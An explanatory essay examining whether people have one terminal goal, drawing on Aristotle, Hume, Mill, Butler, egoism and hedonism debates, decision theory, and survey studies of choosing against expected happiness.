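# Whether people have a single terminal goal, and whether self-sacrifice and wireheading are exceptions

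## What it would mean to have only one terminal goal

A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something they want only because they expect it to bring about something else they want. Philosophers also call terminal goals final ends, ultimate ends or ultimate desires, and they have disagreed since antiquity about how many a person has. Monism about ends is the view that each person has exactly one, which all their other goals serve, while pluralism is the view that a person has several. A moderate pluralist holds that people rarely have only one, which leaves room for exceptions. Self-sacrifice and wireheading are two that are often proposed.

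Self-sacrifice means knowingly accepting death, or a serious risk of it, for another person or a cause. Someone who dies this way gives up everything else they might have done or enjoyed, so it can look as if only one goal mattered to them.

Wireheading means triggering one's own reward circuits directly, for example with an electrode, without the events that normally trigger them. The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) describes it as organisms faking their own reward signals. If a person or animal who could do this did nothing else, the stimulation would seem to be the only thing they wanted.

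Whether either case really is an exception depends on what having a single goal would amount to, and that takes some working out.

### Means and ends

The traditional way to find a terminal goal is to keep asking why someone wants something. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume gives the example of a man who exercises to keep his health, and who wants health because sickness is painful. If someone then asks why he hates pain, he can't give a reason, and Hume thinks nobody could, so avoiding pain is the man's terminal goal.

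The man might instead have said that he wants his health because he needs it for his trade, his trade because it brings in money, and money because it buys pleasure. So one instrumental goal, health, can serve two different ends, although a hedonist would count pleasure and the absence of pain as a single goal. It is hard to tell how many ends Hume himself would count, because in the next paragraph he calls virtue an end too, desirable on its own account, and then adds that people desire it for the immediate satisfaction it gives.

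Asking people why they want something is only as reliable as their answers, and everyday speech blurs the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, points out in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that we use the same verb when we say a man "wants" to save his sister's life and "wants" to give her penicillin. Yudkowsky first tries to separate the two by their conditions. The man wants to give her penicillin only if it will cure her pneumonia. If he expected it to kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her. His wish for her to live seems to have no such condition.

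Suppose a man wants to save a woman for her own sake, and he has the penicillin she needs. If saving her would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would grieve, but he would not give it to her. It would be odd to conclude that he had never cared about her for her own sake. A goal can therefore be terminal even if the person would give it up when the consequences were bad enough.

Yudkowsky's second attempt drops English for a small decision system with four parts. There is a list of possible outcomes and a list of possible actions. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A probability function gives, for each action, the chance of each outcome. In the sister's case the numbers are these:

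| Action | Chance that she lives (utility 1) | Chance that she dies (utility 0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give penicillin | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Do not give penicillin | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its chance, added up over all the outcomes. For penicillin that comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, against 0.3 for doing nothing, and the system picks the action with the higher figure. Penicillin itself has no utility anywhere in the table. The terminal goal is what the utility function scores directly, and here that is whether the sister lives. (Yudkowsky built the system partly to answer philosophers who hold that a mother who dies for her son acts for her own happiness.)

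This system resolves the black hole puzzle. An outcome in it is a whole future, so "she recovers and the Earth is then destroyed" is one outcome with one score. Suppose the brother's utility function assigns 1 point to her recovery and 1,000 points to the survival of the Earth, and suppose he is certain that her recovery would destroy the Earth. Giving penicillin then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 700.3, so he withholds it. He still values her recovery for itself, but he also values the Earth's survival for itself, and values it more.

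This bare version has no instrumental goals, because actions lead directly to outcomes. Instrumental goals return when a planner keeps track of the causes in between. If getting into the car usually leads to the supermarket, and the supermarket to chocolate, the planner can save effort by aiming to get into the car without working through the later steps each time. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as a shortcut of this kind, which is good only while getting into the car still leads to chocolate. Opening the car with a steam shovel would get someone inside, but it would wreck the car they need to reach the supermarket.

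Instrumental goals depend on beliefs about what leads to what, so one practical way to identify them is to see whether they change when those beliefs change. A brother who wants to give his sister penicillin would immediately stop wanting to if he became convinced that it causes pneumonia, but he would care about her as much as before. Aristotle used a similar check when he said that people would still choose honour or pleasure even if nothing else came of them.

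A goal is terminal if a person wants it for its own sake, however important it is to them. A diabetic wants insulin purely as a means, yet would give up almost any treat to get it. People enjoy the taste of a peach for itself, though it hardly matters to them. In the black-hole case, the sister's recovery was a terminal goal with a thousandth of the weight of the other one. So dying for a cause does not show that survival was never a terminal goal for that person, and the cause is not "more terminal" because it outweighed survival.

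This may not fit human beings neatly. Yudkowsky himself thinks the brain does not keep terminal and instrumental goals apart. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel alike as moral beliefs, though banning guns is plainly a means. *Terminal Value*, a wiki page edited by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, goes further and says nobody knows whether people have terminal values that are clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. That is a reason to distrust confident lists of what a given person ultimately wants. It does not particularly support the view that people have only one terminal goal, since someone who mixes up means and ends does not necessarily have a single end.

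### Chains that end in different places

The oldest argument in this area, from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, is that people must have terminal goals, things they want for their own sake. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, Aristotle wrote, the process would go on to infinity and desire would be "empty and vain". He also says that if we desire one end for itself and everything else for the sake of that end, it must be the chief good.

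Many readers have taken Aristotle to argue that because every chain of ends must stop, there is one end at which they all stop. That does not follow. In a note to his translation, Reeve compares a similar step in the previous chapter to inferring that because each boy loves a girl, there is one girl whom all the boys love. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* takes another comparison from the translator Terence Irwin, in which someone reasons that since all roads end somewhere, there is one place where they all end. In logical terms, the inference swaps the order of "for every chain" and "there is an end", which turns a premise that allows different chains to have different ends into the claim that they all share one.

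Suppose Hume's man, who exercises for his health and wants health to avoid pain, also writes to his brother each week because he is fond of him and wants him to be well. One chain of reasons ends with avoiding pain and the other with his brother's welfare. The argument that such chains cannot go on forever does not require either goal to be a means to the other. If the argument works, it shows that a person who acts for reasons has at least one terminal goal, but it does not settle whether there is a second.

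Scholars still dispute whether Aristotle made the mistake. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, lists Elizabeth Anscombe, Peter Geach and J. L. Ackrill among those who think he did. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe rejected the proof of a single final end but kept the more modest conclusion that there must be some chains of reasons if there is to be any intentional action. Most of Aristotle's defenders read him as claiming less. Irwin and others think he supposes a single end without trying to prove it. *The Alleged Fallacy* reads him as describing separate branching trees of activities, each with its own highest end. *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2* reads him as advising that a rational person does better to organise life around one final end. These readings all clear Aristotle of the fallacy, but none proves the monist's claim about what people in fact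 want. A few chapters later, Aristotle himself allows that there may be more than one end of action.

Vranas offers his own reading, which includes a proof. Suppose people pursue every end for the sake of some end *a*, and there is some end they do not pursue for the sake of any other. People pursue everything other than *a* for the sake of *a*, so *a* must be the only end they pursue for no further end. The reasoning is valid, but it assumes a universal end, which a pluralist denies. Vranas does find the start of an argument for that premise in the text: bridle-making serves riding, riding serves generalship, and politics directs them all. This is thin evidence about motives, because the way a city ranks its crafts tells us little about why people do other things, such as going home to their children.

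The argument about infinity also has a gap. Vranas observes that a finite chain of goals can have no last member, because it can run in a circle. Someone might work in order to earn, earn in order to eat, and eat in order to be fit for work. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, says that Aristotle's warning about empty desire appears false as it stands, but defends it as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology. That narrower reading is probably right. A life in which the person wants nothing for itself is logically possible, but few people would recognise it as theirs, if only because they enjoy some of what they eat for its own sake.

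Vranas also points out that people can want something both for itself and for something else. A cellist, for example, might play for the sake of playing and also to contribute to a string quartet. Aristotle says people choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue this way, both for themselves and for happiness, which he regards as the highest end. On the definitions above, such people have several terminal goals, even if one ranks highest. Monism needs the stronger claim that people want everything else *only* as a means to that one goal.

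### A utility function is not a goal

Decision theory can seem to offer a shorter argument for monism, namely that if a rational person maximises utility, then utility must be the one thing that person wants.

The result behind this idea dates from 1944 and belongs to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out for choices among lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known chances. The theorem puts four conditions on a person's preferences:

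- Of any two options, the person finds one at least as good as the other.
- If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- If B is at least as good as A, it remains so when both are mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

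The Encyclopedia's example is a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose she finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. Both scales describe her preferences equally well, because the theorem fixes the numbers only up to a choice of zero and unit. The numbers represent how her preferences for the three cities compare in strength, but not her reasons for liking Bangkok, of which there may be a dozen.

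A single utility function can therefore score many things. For example, someone might rank weeks by the formula 3 × (evenings with friends) + 2 × (concerts). He would consider two evenings with friends for three concerts an even trade, since each is worth 6. He has one utility function but two terminal goals. The 6 reflects the rate at which he would exchange one for the other, not a third thing that he gets from both. Analysts who advise on complicated decisions deliberately build functions like this, with a separate ranking for each dimension of value and a rule for combining them. Under certain assumptions, the result satisfies expected utility theory.

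A person can also have a single goal without having a utility function. In a problem devised by the French economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a draw from a hundred tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between 33 chances in a hundred of $2,500 and 34 chances in a hundred of $2,400, and many of the same people take the 33 chances. The second pair of options is the first pair with the same 66 tickets changed from $2,400 to nothing on both sides, so the fourth condition requires anyone who took the certain money to take the 34 chances. No assignment of utilities to sums of money fits both of their choices, yet money may be the only thing these people care about here. If they also dread the regret of drawing the one losing ticket, that is a second thing they care about, and a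 utility function that includes it can fit both choices.

The claim that "everyone maximises one thing" has a further, more serious problem, which is that it is true of any behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximises a utility function that returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does. The AI researcher Rohin Shah concluded from cases like this that the existence of a utility function that fits a behaviour is no evidence of a goal, since all behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour pursues a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates this argument and accepts it as technically sound.

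Any person can be described as having a single goal if the goal is "doing what she most wants". Suppose a woman spends the morning at work and the evening with a sick friend, then drowns the next day trying to save a stranger. The description fits everything she did, and it would fit any other life equally well. The claim that a person has one goal is only worth making if it identifies the goal independently of the choices it is supposed to explain. We must be able to say in advance what the person would do if the claim were false.

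### Content, trade-off and duration

One test of whether a person has a single terminal goal is whether they ultimately want only one kind of thing. A clear case is the machine that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines in *The Superintelligent Will*, whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The machine might protect itself or gather resources, but only as a means of counting sand. By contrast, Bostrom says that creatures with human-like motives often seem to place some final value on their own survival. *Terminal Value* gives a much longer list for people, including health, friendship, social status, love, curiosity and aesthetic pleasure. A monist can always put a single name over such a list, such as "a good life", but this passes the test only if the name picks out one kind of thing, as "grains counted" does, rather than serving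 as a heading for several.

The trade-off test asks whether a person would give up some of one thing for enough of something else that does not serve it. Someone with a single terminal goal would never trade any of it away like this. The sand-counter would not skip one grain for any amount of music. People trade even their safety. Many say they would not accept any chance of death for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia remarks that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite a tiny chance that a car would kill them. Unless the $10 improves their chance of survival by at least as much as crossing the street reduces it, staying alive is not their only goal.

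Each trade of this kind rules out only one named goal as the person's single terminal goal. The monist can reply that safety and money both serve some third thing, perhaps pleasure, but must then define that thing in terms that pass the content test. A refusal to trade is also weaker evidence for a single goal than it looks. A person might rank two goals so strictly that no amount of the lower one makes up for any loss in the higher, which philosophers call lexical priority. Such a person refuses every such trade but still has two goals, and pursues the lower one whenever the higher is not at stake.

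Duration matters because one goal can settle a choice without being a person's only goal. A swimmer trapped under water wants air, and until he gets it nothing else affects what he does, though he still cares about his daughter and his garden. We can call this dominance, where one goal among several decides what a person does, for a moment or for years, while the others still exist. The longer dominance lasts, the harder it is to distinguish from having a single goal. Goals also change with time. Bostrom notes that people often seem content to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. A person could in principle have one terminal goal at twenty and a different one at fifty. Monism would then be true of each period but not of their whole life, so anyone who says that a person "has only one goal" should specify whether they mean during one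 period or over a whole life.

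## Theories on which every motive serves one end

The best-known candidate for a single terminal goal is a person's own good. Psychological egoism is the view that people ultimately want only what they take to be good for themselves. Psychological hedonism is the version on which this good is pleasure and the absence of pain. Egoists accept that people want to help their children, and even strangers, but think they want this only as a means to some benefit they expect for themselves, whether or not they are aware of that motive.

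The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* illustrates the view with a story about Abraham Lincoln, who was supposedly defending it when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. His companion took this as a refutation. Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the old sow worrying over them.

Among major philosophers, arguably only Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham endorsed egoism outright, and neither gave much argument for it. Bentham wrote that pain and pleasure determine what we do. Hobbes wrote that the object of every voluntary act is the person's own good, but he fits monism less well than this suggests, because "his own good" seems to cover several goals. In *Of the Difference of Manners*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he denies that there is any "utmost aim" and says that happiness in this life consists in moving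 from one desired object to the next. He thinks people seek ever more power partly because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping the means to live well. Once kings are secure, he says, some want fame, others ease, and others admiration.

Egoism is a form of monism only if a person's own good is one kind of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) describes accounts on which self-interest includes knowledge and virtue, whether or not the person desires them. On such an account, a perfect egoist could have several terminal goals, all concerning herself. Hedonism therefore suits a monist better, though even pleasure may not be one thing. The same encyclopedia's *Hedonism* reports a long dispute over whether the pleasures of poetry, sex and a fireside chat have any feeling in common. Hedonists can reply that these pleasures share the quality of being pleasant, much as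 very different sounds can all be loud. Pleasure and pain must also lie on a single scale for a person to want the best balance of the two.

### The argument that people want things for a feeling

One popular argument for hedonism takes the form of a conversation. *What are Emotions?*, an online essay, describes a habit of asking people what they ultimately want in life. Most name several goals and then have to choose one. Suppose someone chooses money. Asked why, he guesses that it would make him feel happy or accomplished. Asked whether he just wants to feel happy, he says "No, no" and gives up.

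The conversation was biased from the start because the man had to drop all but one of his goals, though a hedonist might think he was close to admitting the truth. "Why do you want that?" is also a request for a justification, and people feel pressure to give one. A feeling is the convenient answer because, as Hume noticed about pain, nobody expects a further reason. Someone who wants a thing for its own sake has no further reason to give, so he may well name a feeling when pressed. The essayist, who wants to make kinetic sculptures, denies doing it to feel accomplished, but that isn't proof either, since people are often wrong about their own motives.

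One reader of the essay responded with a thought experiment about an operation that leaves you unable to feel happy about something you care about, even when you know it has happened, but gives you an urge to pursue it anyway. The reader expects most people to refuse the operation, just as they would refuse to feel happy about something that had not really happened (a case related to the "experience machine"). If the reader is right, people want both the thing itself and the happiness of knowing it has happened.

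John Stuart Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that people desire nothing except happiness, though he accepts that they desire virtue, and often money, for its own sake. Money is at first worth only what it will buy. But because people associate it with everything it brings, some come to want to possess it more than they want to spend it. Mill concludes that money has then become part of their happiness.

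The philosopher G. E. Moore objected in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that Mill's talk of "parts" of happiness only blurs means and ends. Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and coins are not part of anyone's pleasant feelings. If a miser wants the coins for themselves, he wants something other than pleasure. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill’s Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) describes a reading on which happiness is still the only thing people desire for itself. On that reading, we can't take Mill entirely literally when he says that virtue becomes part of our happiness and that we desire it as an end. So either Mill is a pluralist, or his "parts" are a figure of speech and he still has to show that the miser wants the coins only for the pleasure they give him.

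Mill argues that people desire only happiness because desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are, strictly speaking, two names for the same psychological fact. He calls this a question of experience, but if the two are one fact, no experience could reveal a desire without the pleasure. The claim also confuses having a pleasant thought with thinking about pleasure. A father may enjoy thinking about his daughter's graduation, but he is thinking about and hoping for her graduation, not his own pleasure.

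Mill also admits that a person of settled virtue may carry out his purposes with no thought of pleasure, even when they bring him more pain than pleasure. Skorupski (2005), in *Happiness, desire and will*, takes him to mean that people can act from a habit of willing and not from any inclination. Mill answers that the habit originally grew out of desire, but that leaves open what the person is now trying to achieve.

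### Butler's objection

In *Upon the Love of Our Neighbor*, a sermon from the 1720s, Joseph Butler argued against hedonists that the desire for a thing comes before the pleasure of getting it. He thought people enjoy eating food but not swallowing a stone because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. Similarly, a runner who finishes second is delighted if she wanted a place in the top three, and disappointed if she only cared about winning. If the pleasure depends on a desire for something else, that desire can't simply be a desire for the pleasure. Butler also said that a person who cared only about his own happiness could not be happy, because happiness consists in getting the other things one wants.

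The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson found a gap in this argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as a chain of causes. Butler's observations support the following sequence:

Desire for food → eating → pleasure

A hedonist can accept all of it and add an earlier step:

Ultimate desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

So Butler has shown that people want food, but not that they want it for its own sake. He could insist that pleasure requires an *ultimate* desire for the food, but the hedonist denies this. His premise that pleasure depends on a prior desire is also too broad if it covers every pleasure. Someone can enjoy the smell of lilac through an open window without having wanted it beforehand.

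The hedonist's extra step is more convincing for food than for some other things. Food tastes good to a hungry person, who could learn to want it as a means to the taste. But a man who hears that his brother has recovered from an illness is pleased because he cares how his brother is. If he cared only for the sake of the pleasure, it is hard to see where the pleasure would come from. A hedonist could say that the man's upbringing linked his brother's welfare to other pleasures, such as company or praise, but would then need to show that the man stops caring once those pleasures are gone.

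Butler's argument removes one of the main reasons for believing hedonism, but it does not refute it. People often feel good after getting what they want, and we would expect this whether they wanted the feeling or the thing itself.

### Doing what one most wants

Another argument for egoism is that everyone acts on their own desires, so everyone is out to satisfy themselves. Butler anticipated this argument too. He replied that we could call every desire "self-love" because it belongs to the person who has it, but we would then need new words to distinguish a man who coolly works out what will be to his advantage from one who ruins himself to take revenge on an enemy or to help a friend. Everyone recognises that the two men want different things, even though both act on their own desires.

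The word "satisfy" causes further confusion. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished wanting one's desire to be satisfied from wanting one's own satisfaction. A desire is satisfied when the thing it is for comes about, whether or not anybody feels anything. Williams imagined a madman whose ultimate desire is for a chimpanzees' tea party in the cathedral. He might arrange for it in his will, in which case he would be dead by the time his desire was satisfied. (The tea party does nobody any good, so this desire is neither selfish nor altruistic. Egoism could be false even if nobody ever cared about anyone else.)

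"People do what they most want" is true, or nearly true, if we set aside weakness of will and let "want" cover every motive. But it then means only that people act on their strongest desire, whatever that desire is for.

Egoists sometimes defend their theory as simpler because it has one motive rather than many. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hedonism points out that anyone who can interpret every action as a search for pleasure can do the same with survival, self-improvement or integrity. These theories are equally simple, and they can't all be right. Simplicity might help us choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well, but it can't show that any of them fits.

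### Happiness as one activity or as many goods

Aristotle thought the highest good was *eudaimonia*, which translators usually translate as "happiness" or "flourishing". It means living well over a whole life, rather than a feeling. He said that everyone agrees on the word but not on what it consists in, so the agreement alone doesn't give people a common goal.

In 1965 the Aristotle scholar W. F. R. Hardie distinguished two forms that such a highest end might take. A dominant end (in a different sense from the earlier one) is a single activity that ranks above all others. Aristotle seems to give contemplation this place in the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. An inclusive end is a life made up of several goods. Hardie thought Aristotle mainly had a dominant end in mind, while J. L. Ackrill argued in 1974 for an inclusive one. Ackrill compared the goods in a happy life to a round of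 golf on holiday, which is part of a good holiday rather than a means to it.

The dominant reading can support real monism, but only if people want everything else solely as a means to contemplation. Such a person would not give up an hour of contemplation for any amount of friendship, unless it led to more or better contemplation. Very few people live like this, and Aristotle said that people choose honour and pleasure partly for their own sake.

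The inclusive reading describes people much better, because it is pluralism with several ends grouped under one name. Suppose a woman's happiness consists of friendship, music and learning. She wants each for itself, and will sometimes give up a concert to see a friend. Mill describes happiness in much the same way. He says each of its ingredients is desirable in itself, and not merely because it adds to a total.

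A monist could answer that a person really wants one thing, a life that combines goods such as music and company. She might skip a concert because she has had plenty of music this month and not much company, which suggests that she cares about the balance of her life as well as its contents. But a balance between things she cared nothing about would be worthless to her, so balance is a further goal and does not replace the others.

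### Survival

Staying alive is a more concrete candidate. The novelist Ayn Rand argued that life is the ultimate value, and *Is Life the Ultimate Value?* (Moen, 2012) examines her reasoning. Rand observed that only living things pursue goals, and that they have to pursue some goals to stay alive. She imagined an indestructible robot that nothing could affect, and concluded that it could have no values because it would have nothing to gain or lose.

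Moen agrees that values exist only for living beings but denies that this makes life their goal. A robot that could never be destroyed but could feel joy and sadness would still have a reason not to burn its house down. Rand's follower Nathaniel Branden argued that anyone who values anything must value life, since life makes valuing possible. Moen replies that this shows at most that they value life to some extent, as even Bostrom's sand-counting machine would.

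Rand did not in fact claim that people care only about survival. Her claim was that they should, and as Moen points out, they would need no ethics to tell them so if they already did. As a description of people, the theory fails on suicide alone, and Moen's other examples show that it fails in more ordinary choices as well:

- A patient can pay $5 for an anaesthetic before an operation. It will prevent agony but make no difference to the outcome.
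- A condemned prisoner can choose between a lethal injection, which takes ten minutes, and crucifixion, which takes two days.
- A man with two years to live can buy a drug that will give him two or three more months. It costs 75% of his salary and will keep him constantly nauseous.

Moen thinks the patient should pay, the prisoner should choose the injection, and the man should refuse the drug if the poverty and nausea are bad enough. Most people would surely do the same. The prisoner gives up almost two days of life to avoid pain, so by the trade-off test, survival is not his only goal.

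Moen concludes that happiness is the ultimate value, and that Rand may have meant life only as the standard that guides people toward it, which would make survival instrumental. But his examples show only that people care about suffering as well as staying alive, not that happiness is all they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers an example against that claim, in which a dying person fights to stay alive while fully understanding that the time left holds much pain and little or no pleasure. A hedonist can insist that this person secretly hopes for some pleasure, but it is at least as plausible that people want both to avoid pain and to live, and that either desire can be the stronger one.

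### What shaped a motive and what the person wants

Scientific versions of monism usually begin with a process that shaped all our motives. The broadest such process is natural selection. Our ancestors' desires helped them leave descendants, so everything we want may seem to serve reproductive fitness, meaning success in passing on our genes.

This confuses the cause of a desire with its content. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we may feel thirst only because it helped our ancestors to survive and breed, but a thirsty person wants water. The psychologist William James made the point with a steamship, which burns coal throughout its voyage but does not sail in order to burn coal. A couple who use contraception want sex and are trying not to have descendants, so it would be strange to say that their real goal was to have as many as possible.

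Sober and Wilson argue that natural selection probably gave people several terminal goals. Their example is parental care. A parent who ultimately wanted only pleasure would help a crying child only if she believed that helping would bring her more pleasure than anything else she could do. A parent who simply wants the child to do well needs no such belief, so fewer things can keep her from helping.

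This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism notes that natural selection does not always provide a back-up (people have only one liver) and that it often works through feelings, as when fear makes us run from danger. A parent's direct wish for the child's good might also be too weak to outweigh other desires. Without knowing how strong each motive would be, we can't tell which kind of parent would be more reliable.

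Homeostasis is the process by which the body keeps its temperature, water, salt and other conditions within the range it needs to stay alive. A monist could argue that everything people do serves this balance. Eating when hungry and drinking when thirsty obviously do, and so does pulling a hand off a hot stove. Earning wages does so indirectly, by paying for food and heating.

But people don't experience homeostasis as a single goal. Someone who is cold wants to be warm, and someone short of salt craves salty food, and neither needs to know what homeostasis is. Warmth can't make up for a lack of salt, so the body has several targets. People also go on dates and learn the violin, and some starve themselves to death for a political cause. A hunger striker's body still works to restore its balance, which he feels as hunger, but he wants something else more. Bodily needs are among the hardest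 goals to ignore for long, but they aren't the only goals people have.

The most serious scientific candidate is reward. In psychology and neuroscience, a reward is anything that makes the behaviour before it more likely to happen again. In 1964 the philosopher Michael Slote based a case for egoism on the learning theories of the time. According to these theories, people begin with a few basic drives, such as hunger, thirst and sex, and acquire all their other motives because these help satisfy the basic ones. The case depended on the claim that acquired motives never become independent of the basic drives, so the desire to help others would die out if helping stopped leading to any basic reward.

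That was a testable claim, but psychologists have since largely abandoned the theory behind it. There is also evidence that children as young as 14 months spontaneously help people who seem to need it, which is very early to have learned that helping benefits them. An egoist could still say that they are born expecting a benefit. Even if Slote's argument had succeeded, it would not have established monism, because hunger, thirst and sex are separate goals.

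In 1990 the philosopher Carolyn Morillo argued, mainly from research on rats, that people ultimately want only certain reward events in their own brains, because these are satisfying in themselves. She admitted that the idea was highly speculative. It assumed that the brain's reward centre is also its pleasure centre, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have since found that an animal's motivation to get something can change independently of its pleasure in having it. This independence of wanting and liking, as the two processes are usually called, makes it much harder to treat reward and pleasure as a single goal.

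A weaker version of the theory is that people choose whatever they predict will be rewarding. A commenter on *What are Emotions?* who researches decision-making in the brain suggests that this is the right answer to "why do you want that?" It may be a good account of how the brain selects goals, but selecting goals by expected reward can still produce many different goals, and the person who has them need not want reward.

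The essay's writer replied by contrasting two people. One wants a cookie because it will make him feel good. The other, like Mill's miser, now wants money for its own sake, because his brain so often predicted that money would lead to feeling good. Reward explains both desires, but only the first person is seeking the feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same reasoning to egoism. Perhaps infants want only their own good and learn to care about others because doing so benefits them. If they later care about others for those others' sake, egoism is false of them, regardless of how the caring began.

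### Which versions evidence could refute

Critics often complain that nothing could count against egoism or hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a choice between wrestling training that will hurt your knees and an evening at home with a plate of linguine. A hedonist can say that you stayed home for the pleasure of the food, or that if you went, you must have expected some pleasure from the training or from feeling tough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that egoists do say what would refute them, which is one ultimate desire for something other than one's own good. The only difficulty, it says, is detecting such a desire.

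Which side is right depends on the version of the theory. No evidence could refute the claim that people act to satisfy their own desires, or that they all want happiness if happiness includes whatever they want for its own sake. Nor could evidence refute hedonism if "finding it pleasant" just means desiring it. A weak form of hedonism holds that pleasure and pain have some influence on what we do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view as generally accepted and not especially useful. It doesn't support monism, since a pluralist can accept it too.

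Hedonism can be refuted if its defenders say in advance which pleasure or relief a person is after. If a woman helps a stranger only to relieve her own distress, she should lose interest in helping once she can get the same relief more easily by walking away. The psychologist Daniel Batson based a series of experiments on this kind of reasoning. The claim that people ultimately want reward itself can also be tested, because someone who wanted nothing else should prefer direct stimulation of the brain's reward circuits to anything that normally triggers them.

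Theories that people want only survival, only fitness or only bodily balance are also definite, and ordinary life already refutes them. Survival, fitness and bodily balance still help explain why people have the desires they have.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka offered a more cautious theory called predominant egoism. On his view, people act unselfishly, but rarely, and mostly when the cost to them is small and the gain to others large, or when they are helping friends, family or a favourite cause. Evidence could refute this theory too, for example if large sacrifices for strangers turned out to be common. It is much more believable than strict egoism, but only because Kavka allows that people sometimes want something other than their own good.

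## Evidence that people want several things for their own sake

If hedonists are right, a person who expects one option to make her happier will choose it. Economists have tested a very similar claim because governments increasingly use happiness surveys to judge their policies. If people also want things other than happiness, those surveys are a poor guide to what they would choose.

### Choosing the less happy option

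Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, gave 2,699 people pairs of options to consider. The respondents were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and students at Cornell University. In one pair, the first job pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night. The second pays $140,000, but its unusual hours leave time for only about six. Most respondents said which option they would choose and also which would make them happier (or, in some versions, more satisfied with life).

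The two answers matched 83% of the time, which seems to support hedonism, but random errors would produce mismatches in both directions about equally often, and these mostly went one way. In Denver, 12% of people expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, while only 1% did the reverse. Among the Cornell students, the figures were 23% and 1%. When the students chose between an apple and an orange, only 5% of their answers differed, with no clear lean in either direction. But 35% chose a more practical career over following their interests, even though they expected following their interests to make them happier.

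The researchers also asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life, and estimated how much each helped to predict choices after controlling for the student's own expected happiness. Happiness was by far the best predictor. One extra point on its seven-point scale was associated with an increase of 0.46 points on the six-point choice scale, compared with 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the family's happiness, and 0.06 for social status. Adding all eleven aspects raised the share of variation in choices explained only from 38% to 41%, but for the choice between interests and career it rose from 24% to 37%.

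A hedonist should expect purpose to add nothing here, because it would matter only through the happiness it brings. Inaccurate answers about happiness could make purpose appear to add something, so Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 230 students twice and used the differences between their answers to correct for error. Purpose, control, family and status all still mattered. Only 7% of the students said that any of their mismatches had been a mistake. Many explained that they were weighing their own happiness against that of family or friends. Others mentioned giving up short-lived happiness for long-term career success, which is weaker evidence for pluralism because a successful career might make them happier later.

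In a variation that comes close to the trade-off test, some of the Denver patients chose between an easier, well-paid life and one that would bring them fame after their death, at three different levels of income. On average, 12% chose against their own expected happiness at any given level, but 22% did so at one or more levels. Someone who picks the happier option at one income level may give it up at another, so the 83% overstates how consistently people choose happiness.

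Even the matching answers are weaker evidence for hedonism than they seem. *Would you choose to be happy?* (Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos, 2017) includes an analogy from a reviewer. Suppose we ask people which of two lives they would choose, and which would make them smile more. They would probably name the same life both times, but we wouldn't conclude that their main goal is to smile. They expect to smile because they would get what they want, much as Butler said about pleasure.

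To get around this, Adler and colleagues stated the level of happiness in each option. They asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between, for example, feeling satisfied with life without enough money to get by, and having enough money without feeling satisfied. Overall, about 60% chose the happier or more satisfied life, but the figure depended heavily on what they would have to give up. In the British sample, 77% chose satisfaction over career success, and between 61% and 66% chose it over income, family or education, but only 31% chose it over physical health.

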